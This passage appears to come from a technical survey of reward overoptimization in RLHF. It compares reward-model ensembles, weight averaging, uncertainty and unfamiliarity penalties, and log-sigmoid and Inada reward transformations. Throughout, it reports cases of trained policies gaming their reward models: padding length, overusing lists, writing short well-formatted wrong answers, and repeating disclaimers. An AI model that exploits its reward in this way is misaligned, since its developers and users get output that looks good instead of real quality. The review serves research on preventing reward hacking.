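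Four members did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four in most cases. If errors were fully independent, a fifth model should still have helped a little. The results changed little across a range of λ values, and the best value in best-of-n was 0.5. Raising one model's score while the others stay fixed increases the combined reward only until that score is 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one unit of reward at λ = 0.5 and five at λ = 0.1.

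### The unit of the variance penalty

A limit of one unit is strict if scores typically differ by ten and irrelevant if they differ by a tenth. Writing *m* for the mean and *v* for the variance, multiplying all scores by *c* gives

c × m − λ × c² × v = c × (m − cλ × v)

so the new scores rank responses as the old ones would have done with a penalty of cλ. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the amount subtracted.

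Doubling the scores doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so a penalty proportional to the standard deviation leaves the ranking unchanged. To keep the same trained policy, a developer has to double κ whether the penalty uses the standard deviation or the variance. With a variance penalty, the developer must also halve λ.

Label noise can unintentionally change the scale of the reward scores. If the gold model always preferred the better response and the researchers then reversed 25% of the labels, the better response in each training pair would have a 75% chance of being labeled as preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that probability corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. With correct labels, the difference has no such limit, and training can push it to 3 or more. The same λ may therefore represent a different degree of caution with and without label noise.

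Rescaling the scores before combining them could remove this effect. Coste and colleagues list learning rates, batch sizes and sampling settings in their appendix, but they don't state there whether or how they normalised the reward models' scores. Their results on λ suggest that the exact value didn't matter much for these models, but don't show which value to use with reward models on another scale.

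### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model makes overoptimization measurable by supplying a known answer, but a response with a higher gold score is not always better. Coste and colleagues print sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model gave a long, repetitive answer that kept calling the airport a major hub. The conservative rules avoided the repetition, but the answer under the minimum rule placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the one under the variance penalty placed it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of the centre. If the gold model doesn't penalise such errors, a rule that prevents them won't score higher for doing so.

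Random label reversals are also a mild form of human error because they favor no particular kind of response. Raters who consistently prefer long answers teach all five models the same mistake, and ensembles have had less success with human preference data. The simulation also has only one true reward, so testing a rule for conflicting goals would take two gold models and a way to weigh them.

### A 2025 comparison with GPT-4o as the judge

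The conservative rules did less well in later experiments. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of four. Most of the existing methods they tested still overoptimized, including the ensembles with the minimum and the variance penalty. This may not conflict with the earlier results, because they describe no KL penalty for the ensemble runs, and the conservative rules had also failed without one in the earlier experiments. Responses grew almost to the maximum permitted length under the variance penalty, as they did with ordinary PPO, but were shorter under the minimum.

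Dai and colleagues propose a method that detects unfamiliar text instead of disagreement. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. When the policy chooses a token that the reward model gives a probability below 0.0001, the training algorithm assigns the result a very low value. It does not directly penalize other tokens.

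The evidence for this approach comes from three PPO runs. On responses made only of familiar tokens, the reward model agreed with the gold model in 72% to 76% of comparisons. On responses with unfamiliar tokens, agreement fell to 58% to 62%. The share of unfamiliar responses also rose during ordinary PPO, so the policy was moving toward responses on which the reward model was less reliable.

Because human preferences vary more than a gold model's scores, Dai and colleagues ran another test with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human judges. They trained the reward model on an existing preference dataset and compared policies after 79 and 158 steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy to the starting policy.

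| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum over an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Penalty for unfamiliar tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

After 158 steps, the policy trained with the token penalty also beat the one trained with the minimum in 56.8% of comparisons. Without error margins, a difference of one or two points means little, but the minimum seems to have prevented most of the decline without finding much improvement. Critics of worst-case rules would expect this loss of performance. But if a prompt is so unusual that every good answer contains unfamiliar text, the token penalty discourages the good answers too.

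### The minimum without a reward model

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward, which is κ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

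Barla and colleagues split the preference data into parts and train one policy on each. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data, because reward models trained on less data are worse. Splitting the data makes the members' errors more independent, which the proof for the new method requires. The drawback of having less data per member showed in the experiments, where the models with 7 billion parameters performed best with two members and worse with more.

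The usual version of the method produces text by taking the lowest probability that any member gives each possible next token, then rescaling these minima to sum to one. Suppose one member gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The minima are 10%, 25% and 5%, which become 25%, 62.5% and 12.5% after rescaling. This makes B the most likely token, although neither member gives it the highest probability. Averaging the probabilities would have made A the most likely.

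The exact version works with whole responses and corrects for the zero-point problem. For each prompt, it shifts each member's implied reward by that member's average over responses in the other members' data, so that the minimum compares gains over a similar reference point. This correction requires several responses to the same prompt, and the token-by-token version omits it.

For finite numbers of prompts and responses, the theoretical result limits how far the combined policy can fall short of any other policy. The limit depends on how well the data cover that other policy. If a policy always gives one response to a prompt, and that response makes up half the data, the coverage term is 2. If the response makes up 1% of the data, the term is 100, and the same guarantee needs 50 times as much data. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding term depends on the worst-covered policy, even if nobody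 would want that policy. With one prompt, 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, the proof's conservative formula requires an ensemble of 32 members, whereas three gave the best performance in an experiment of that size.

In larger tests, Barla and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to compare the trained policies' responses to 805 prompts with those of the initial policy. The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for a few passes through the data and then fell. With a suitable ensemble size, the minimum rule's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table compares the minimum rule with two other methods for preventing overoptimization, taking each method at its best point in training. One penalizes the policy more heavily than usual for moving away from the initial policy, and the other adds ordinary training to imitate the responses in the data.

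| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum over an ensemble | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Stronger charge for distance | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with imitation | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The margins of error are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the advantage is clear in this test. It may be partly because other language models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in the data, which made closeness to the starting policy a poor guide to what the data covered. In a small simulation with three possible responses, the best one made up 93% of the data, but the starting policy almost never chose it. The distance-based method treated that response as uncertain and rejected it, while the minimum over an ensemble found it.

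The comparison doesn't show how much the minimum contributes, because it includes no plain average of the same members. Another result suggests that strong caution may be unnecessary. Barla and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean probability of a whole response. No number in a set of L can lie more than √(L − 1) standard deviations below the mean, so a multiple of √(L − 1) is at least as cautious as taking the minimum, and the theoretical guarantee still holds. That multiple is about 1.4 for three members, but 0.1 worked better in practice. This rule, which is close to a plain average, had the highest win rate when they compared ways of generating text.

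The exact minimum over whole responses was also very slow, taking around 80 hours for one evaluation, compared with about 4 hours for the nearly average rule. The program draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely it is under another member. As training continued, the members' likely responses overlapped less, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and the program often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could answer "I do not know" when the attempts run out, which in bargaining terms would be the disagreement point.

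## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

The argument for cautious rules assumes that reward models make largely independent errors. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this assumption more severely by using human-annotated data instead of labels from a gold model. They found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it, because all members share some errors.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

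Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it for a narrower job such as scoring responses. The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times, with different starting weights and a different sample of the same web text each time. They then fine-tuned each one with five random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. They did this at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

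The reward models for two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully as a digital assistant, learned from human comparisons of two responses. The third task was to summarise news articles without contradicting them, and its reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they picked the summary that raters preferred in 71.4% of Reddit comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one for 43% of posts if they shared a pretraining run, and for only 26% if they did not.

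The reward models' scores also diverged. An ordinary summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that selected it, 2.63 under models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 under models from other runs. The gain measured by models from other runs was therefore about 76% of the gain measured by the selecting model. The figure was 80% for the smallest models and 74% for the middle size, so larger models did not close the gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

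This comparison detects only errors that differ between models. A mistake that all 25 make raises all three scores, so the real share of the gain is probably lower than 76%.

### A free constant for every prompt

Before they could combine the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves open. If r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then so does

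r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number for each prompt *x*. Two reward models that agree about every comparison can therefore give scores that are 10 points apart on one prompt and equal on the next.

As the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed, shifting all of one model's scores by the same amount can change the winner under the minimum, the median or a penalty for disagreement, but not under the mean. If one of three models scores every response to a prompt far below the others, the minimum comes from that model. If one model's scores are far higher and another's far lower, the median comes from the third. In both cases the ensemble ranks the responses as a single reward model would, and that model may differ from prompt to prompt.

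The remedy is an extra term in training. For each pair, with r⁺ the score of the preferred response and r⁻ the score of the other, the reward model minimises

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

with η set to 0.01. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the first term alone but changes the second, which is smallest when the two scores sum to zero. A pair that differs by 2 points then gets scores of 1 and −1. Every model places its zero halfway between the same two recorded responses, so a minimum or median across models has a meaning. On new prompts this works only as well as the models generalise. The added term doesn't depend on the difference between the scores, so it does nothing to fix the unit. The news task needed no such correction because its labels applied to single examples, not pairs.

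### The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members

The table shows best-of-n results for the largest reward models, using 64 samples for Reddit summaries and 32 for assistant replies. Each figure is the share of prompts on which an even larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy.

| Rule | Reddit, different pretraining | Reddit, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining |
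|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% on Reddit summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies. The mean had the highest win rate in every column of the results table, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall. The missing zero point can't explain this, because they had already corrected for it. On Reddit summaries, even the worst rule for combining scores did better with varied pretraining than the best rule did without it. With the smallest reward models on the same task, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%. Weak models may disagree enough for this penalty to do more good than harm.

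The differences were larger under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model. When the ensemble's scores were averaged, the evaluator's score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with shared pretraining, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with varied pretraining. At the lower KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean slightly improved the result with shared pretraining, from 0.04 to 0.24, but worsened it with varied pretraining, from 1.22 to 0.64. This is one setting of one task, but it doesn't repeat the clear advantage that the variance penalty had in Coste and colleagues' simulation.

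The T5 evaluator was trained on the same human judgements as the models it was checking, so it may have shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, another Google language model, which had not been trained on those judgements. Ensembles still beat single models. But PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse, and the differences between types of ensemble in best-of-n on the assistant task were not statistically significant.

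### Exploits that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining, and against each of the five alone. They then looked at how the policies' writing had changed.

On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members, against about 8% in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and soon lost many of their numbers.

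Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members scored these changes as improvements. If so, a more cautious rule for combining the scores would not have helped. When a change raises every member's score by at least one point, it also raises the mean, the median and the minimum by at least one point. A penalty for disagreement has little effect when the scores rise together.

These exploits probably have different causes. Raters preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries and slightly more copying, so every reward model could learn the same weak association, and the policy could then take length and copying much too far. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the models must have learned to favor them from something other than how often raters chose them. Lists are also less clearly a fault, since some users like them and Eisenstein and colleagues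 infer the exploit from the distance between the policy's answers and the human data.

The news summaries had a different problem, which was that the reward left out informativeness. A summary that claims less is less likely to contradict the article, so its high score for consistency may be accurate. Training more models of consistency, however diverse, wouldn't reward informativeness, so a developer would need a separate reward for it. Bargaining between rival readings of a goal would have the same limitation if every reading omitted something the user wanted.

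### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose the errors of *k* reward models have variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Averaging a thousand would still leave about 50%. Varied pretraining helps by lowering the correlation, which adding more models of the same kind can't do.

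The models' errors also tend to be most correlated on the outputs that optimisation pushes the policy towards. Five models trained on summaries of about 30 words might each learn that an extra word is worth about 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between models. For a 40-word summary, they would add about 0.5 points for length and differ by about 0.05. For a 430-word summary, they would add about 20 points and differ by about 2.

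The minimum score keeps rising with length as long as all five models give higher scores for extra words. The mean minus the standard deviation also rises, by 0.045 per word. A variance penalty eventually stops the increase because variance grows with the square of the length, but with λ = 0.5 this happens only after 2,000 extra words.

Nothing in the human comparisons showed where extra length stops helping. The five models agree at 430 words because they extend the same trend in the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate findings would be. Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. They say ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the training data is informative, but underestimate it far from that data.

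### Merging reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The method fine-tunes one pretrained model several times, with different settings and data orders, then sets each weight in a new network to the average of the corresponding weights. This works only because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models similar. The new network takes no more compute to run than one member, but the method cannot use the varied pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

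Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each training run either learns a feature of the text or misses it. Averaging scores over many runs gives a feature influence proportional to *p*, the probability that a run learns it. Averaging weights makes the influence proportional to *p*², because the part of the network that extracts the feature and the part that uses it must both have learned it. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has 9 times the influence of one that 10% learn under score averaging, and 81 times under weight averaging. Weight averaging thus suppresses mistakes peculiar to one run, such as memorising a wrong label. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, weight averaging memorised fewer of them than score averaging and was slightly more accurate on new kinds of summary.

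The same formula implies that averaging favors errors that every run shares. A preference for length that every run learns has *p* = 1, so it keeps its full influence, while rarer features, including useful ones, lose influence. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average probably will too.

In the main experiment on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. The judge was the same PaLM language model that labelled the training data, so systematic mistakes in the labels would not show up in this figure. Scores from a separate reward model with different pretraining showed the familiar rise and fall in quality. Averaging more models delayed the fall, but going from six to ten did not raise the peak.

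Fu and Xue (*UMM-RM*, 2026) merge parts of one network. They copy some of its layers into eight parallel versions, called experts, and train the enlarged network on human preferences. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training, they combine the eight into one by a weighted average that gives the always-active expert 75% of the weight. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long.

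The merged model generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty when four or six of the seven optional experts were active in training. The gold score still fell after its peak. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest, while the four-expert version lost more often than it won.

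Fu and Xue point out that ensembles and WARM remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases. The objection also applies to their own method, because all eight experts start from the same weights and learn from the same data. Their gold model learned from that data too, so it is poorly suited to detecting biases that came from the data. There is little reason to expect either form of merging to remove shared errors.

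### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

A response far from the training data can look suspicious even if all reward models agree about it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure this distance inside a single reward model. The model's last layer represents each response as a list of numbers, *e*, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

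U = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where *M* sums up the representations of all training responses, plus a small constant for each direction, and *b* sets the overall size. Suppose that constant is 1. A step of length 1 in a direction that no training response used has an uncertainty of *b*. If the training responses contributed 99 in that direction, the uncertainty is only a tenth as large. In the example of summary length, U could keep growing as summaries moved away from the data, even if five reward models would have agreed about them.

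Zhang and colleagues derive U from a bound on the gap between the estimated and true reward, assuming an infinitely wide network. They omit the bound's additional constant term because it is the same for every response. U therefore covers only errors in the weights of the last layer. It can stay low if the representation doesn't distinguish a false claim from a true one, or if raters consistently favoured the wrong answer.

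In tests with a gold reward model, U rose as the gap between the learned and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked that gap less well, particularly on Reddit summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues look for the last-layer weights, within the range of uncertainty, that minimise the policy's average reward relative to a set of reference responses. They apply the same pessimistic weights to all responses. This is less cautious than penalising each response separately, much as the whole-route minimum was less cautious than the stepwise one for Alice's robot.

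GPT-4 and human labellers compared this method with an ensemble that had a penalty for disagreement. Both used reward models trained on human preferences. The method won 77% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and lost 20%, and on assistant dialogue it won 43% and lost 30.5%. The ensemble's members had 3 billion parameters each, compared with 7 billion for the single model, so the result partly reflects model size. The reference responses also contributed to the result. On Reddit summaries, the method beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, but only by 55% to 39% when PPO used the same references.

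In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unfamiliar responses in best-of-n, much as Dai and colleagues penalise unfamiliar tokens. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the policy. A large prediction error suggests an unusual response, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. They first standardise the reward and the error to a mean of zero and a variance of one, using a separate set of responses, so that the size of the penalty doesn't depend on arbitrary units.

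The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the true reward was whether its final answer was correct, so no evaluator could share the reward model's mistakes. The small network was trained only on school maths problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
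|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Yu and colleagues think the reward model could no longer identify good reasoning there and instead scored responses on superficial signs of quality. The penalty doesn't measure the quality of reasoning either, but it keeps the choice close to what the policy normally writes.

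In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long step-by-step solution first among 1,000 responses, although its answer was wrong and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first. Excessive length is one of the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every member of an ensemble, so these examples are evidence that a penalty for unfamiliarity can catch errors that disagreement between members would miss. Some of the benefit may come from format, though, since a missing final line is unusual.

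The penalty also works only if the small network predicts poorly on unusual text. Larger versions of the network predicted the representations more accurately but selected correct answers slightly less often. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks predicting unfamiliar responses too well. Because the penalty applies to unusual text in general, it can keep an original, correct solution from being selected, just as it can an exploit.

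Measures of distance can therefore remove some shared errors, but only where the exploit looks different from the responses used to define what is normal. They don't correct a mistaken preference that applies to ordinary text, such as a slight bias towards longer summaries. To correct that, a developer needs new evidence about what people want. The most direct source, which Ramé and colleagues mention, is fresh human judgements of the policy's responses as it changes, but then people must keep rating responses and the developer must repeatedly retrain the reward model.

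## Concave transformations applied to each reward before adding

Developers who want answers to be both helpful and harmless usually score each quality separately and add the scores, sometimes with weights. A very high score on one can then make up for a very low score on the other. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model trained on maths problems received equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

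One remedy is to pass each reward through a concave function, a curve that flattens as it rises, before adding the results. A point gained on a low score then adds more to the total than a point gained on a high score.

### The chance of beating a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their curve from a definition of what training should achieve. They suppose that every response is either good or not, and that the trained policy should write what the starting policy would write if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means

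target probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × P(good | x, y)

Training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability by e^(u/κ), where *u* is the reward. With κ = 1, the two expressions agree if

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y)

Other values of κ raise the probability of being good to the power 1/κ, which makes the policy more or less selective.

Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula already gives the probability of that, so the reward becomes

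u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This is the log-sigmoid transformation. Subtracting the reference response's reward also cancels the free constant C(x).

A response 3 points below the reference gets a transformed reward of −3.05, one level with it gets −0.69, and one 3 points above it gets −0.05. Below the reference the curve is nearly straight, and above it the curve soon levels off just under zero. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With κ = 1, training on the raw reward favours the second by a factor of 10, while training on the transformed reward favours it by a factor of only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

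### Passing every test at once

With several rewards, each has its own reference and so its own test. If the judgements are independent, the probability that a response passes all the tests is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log P(good on all) = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref)

Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours responses that are likely to pass every test, which Wang and colleagues describe as a logical AND. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but their chances of passing both tests are 81% and 45%, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response.

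The position of the reference determines how much balance matters. The three responses from earlier have scores of 9, 8 and 1 (A), 5, 5 and 5 (B), and 7, 6 and 3 (C). If every reward model has the same reference, A wins when the reference is 10, as it does under the mean. C wins when it is 7, and B wins when it is 4, as it does under the minimum rule. When all scores are far below the reference, the curve is nearly straight, so the rule amounts to plain addition. When all are far above it, the lowest score accounts for most of the remaining risk of failing, so the rule behaves like a smoothed minimum.

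The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, whether a rater finds the response helpful does not depend on whether they find it harmless. This is roughly plausible for these two properties, but it fails for an ensemble whose members all score the same property. If five near-identical reward models each give a response an 80% chance of beating the reference, its actual chance is still about 80%, but multiplying the five probabilities gives 33%.

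### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on dialogues from Anthropic, with about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a separate 220-million-parameter reward model for each property and used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time. The reference for harmlessness was the reward of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 responses from the starting policy. At every KL divergence they tested, the transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw one, whether the judge was a larger T5 reward model or PaLM 2. Policies trained on the raw reward increasingly wrote lists or advised users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both tendencies were much weaker with the transformed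 reward. The transformation leaves little to gain from lists once a response scores well above the reference, though it doesn't correct the shared preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

Wang and colleagues combined the two properties by summing the transformed rewards, and compared this with a weighted sum of the raw rewards. For the weighted sum, they reported the best of the nine weights they tried. A response won if the T5 judge scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. They plot the win rates only as curves. The transformed sum had the higher win rate in best-of-n with up to 191 samples (a KL divergence of about 4.3) and throughout the reinforcement learning runs. At high KL divergence the weighted sum's win rate fell, and the gap became much larger.

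The researchers use this pattern to separate the two benefits of the transformation. Best-of-n and lightly trained policies stay close to the starting policy, where there is little overoptimization to prevent, so the researchers attribute the advantage there mainly to the logical AND. Further away, reduced overoptimization adds to the advantage. As a more direct check, they compared the scores of responses from policies at similar distances from the starting policy. With the transformed sum, a response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores were often close together, whereas the weighted sum produced many responses with one score far above the other.

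The two effects also interact. Under the weighted sum, the policy reached very high harmlessness scores, then exploited the helpfulness reward model more than it did when helpfulness was the only reward. Wang and colleagues think this happened because it kept the policy's helpfulness scores up.

The best-of-n comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The references were the starting policy's median rewards, so the transformed sum measured nearly the same thing as the judge's test, while the weighted sum measured something else. The result is good evidence that the method produces balanced responses, but it can't show that users would want that much balance. The T5 judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors.

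*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the log-sigmoid with a single reward, a different policy and a weak KL penalty. The log-sigmoid did not prevent overoptimization, since the learned reward kept rising while the win rate fell, but it avoided the near-total collapse seen with the raw reward. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the raw reward had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting policy, compared with 47.6% for the log-sigmoid. Using the probability σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm raised this to 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have both an upper and a lower limit because extreme values destabilise PPO, and the log-sigmoid has no lower limit.

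### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from economics. The Inada conditions describe how a person's utility might depend on the amount of a good, such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less, and the benefit of another piece approaches zero when bread is unlimited and infinity when there is none. Their Inada transformation is

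(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ), if r > τ

β(r − τ), if r ≤ τ

When γ = 1, the first line becomes log(r − τ + 1). The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, the penalty factor β sets how steeply the transformed reward drops for scores below it, and γ sets how quickly further gains above it lose value. The function follows the Inada conditions only loosely, since its slope below the threshold stays at β instead of approaching infinity.

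They searched a grid of 24 settings for the harmlessness reward, chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, and left the helpfulness reward unchanged. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. The table compares their totals.

| Rule | Helpful 4, harmless −3 | Helpful 0.5, harmless 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Inada transformation of harmlessness | −2 | 0.91 |
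| Log-sigmoid of both, references at 0 | −3.07 | −0.95 |

In the second row, the harmlessness score of −3 doubles to −6, so the total is 4 − 6 = −2. The score of 0.5 becomes log 1.5, or about 0.41, so the total is 0.91.

Both transformations rank the balanced response higher, but only under the Inada transformation can enough helpfulness make up for the first response's harm. Raising that response's helpfulness from 4 to 7 lifts its Inada total to 1, which puts it ahead of the balanced response. Under the log-sigmoid, no amount of helpfulness would be enough, because the helpfulness term can never rise above zero and the harmlessness term stays at −3.05. The chosen Inada setting penalizes harm more heavily but doesn't limit how much harm helpfulness can offset.

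### Results and ablations

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for the policy and both reward models, and trained on the same Anthropic data. A Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters judged the policy trained on the transformed reward against one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the transformed-reward policy had a win rate of 0.75 excluding ties. But 55% of the comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a preference rate of 0.61. On helpfulness, the win rate excluding ties and the preference rate were both 0.52.

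The policy trained on the plain sum gave poor answers, with smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and repeated disclaimers that it was not a doctor, even when the question was about hot dog toppings. The comparison used a single KL penalty, so it can't show whether the concave transformation combined the rewards better or just reduced overoptimization, as a stronger penalty might have done.

The first three rows below show the chosen setting and two ablations, each of which removes one part of the transformation. The last two rows come from the appendix, where Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the transformation to helpfulness instead. When β = 1 and γ is 0 instead of 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, which only shifts the reward by a constant.

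| Change to the rewards | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness preference | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness, β = 1, γ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Harmlessness, β = 2, γ = 0 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Helpfulness plus 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness plus 5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

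Removing the flattening (γ = 0) leaves a function that is linear on each side of the threshold and twice as steep below it. This version's average across the two preference rates was slightly higher than the full transformation's, so the logarithm may add little. Removing the extra penalty (β = 1) made the policy evade questions, and its helpfulness fell sharply. This is odd, because with β = 1 the policy never gains more from harmlessness than under the plain sum, and at positive scores it gains less.

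The last two rows, which add a constant to the helpfulness reward, are a more serious problem. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, yet adding 3 matched the main result almost exactly, and adding 5 gave a quite different result. A constant can affect training, for example through the network that estimates expected reward, and training runs also vary by chance. Either way, a difference as large as the main result can arise without applying any curve to the rewards. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 don't appear to include this variation between runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the Inada curve, though the argument for penalising low scores more heavily may be sound.

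### Summed logarithms and the Nash product

Both methods are related to Nash bargaining because

Σ log(uᵢ − dᵢ) = log [(u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₖ − dₖ)]

The logarithm rises with its argument, so the option with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest Nash product. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) writes the Nash solution in this form.

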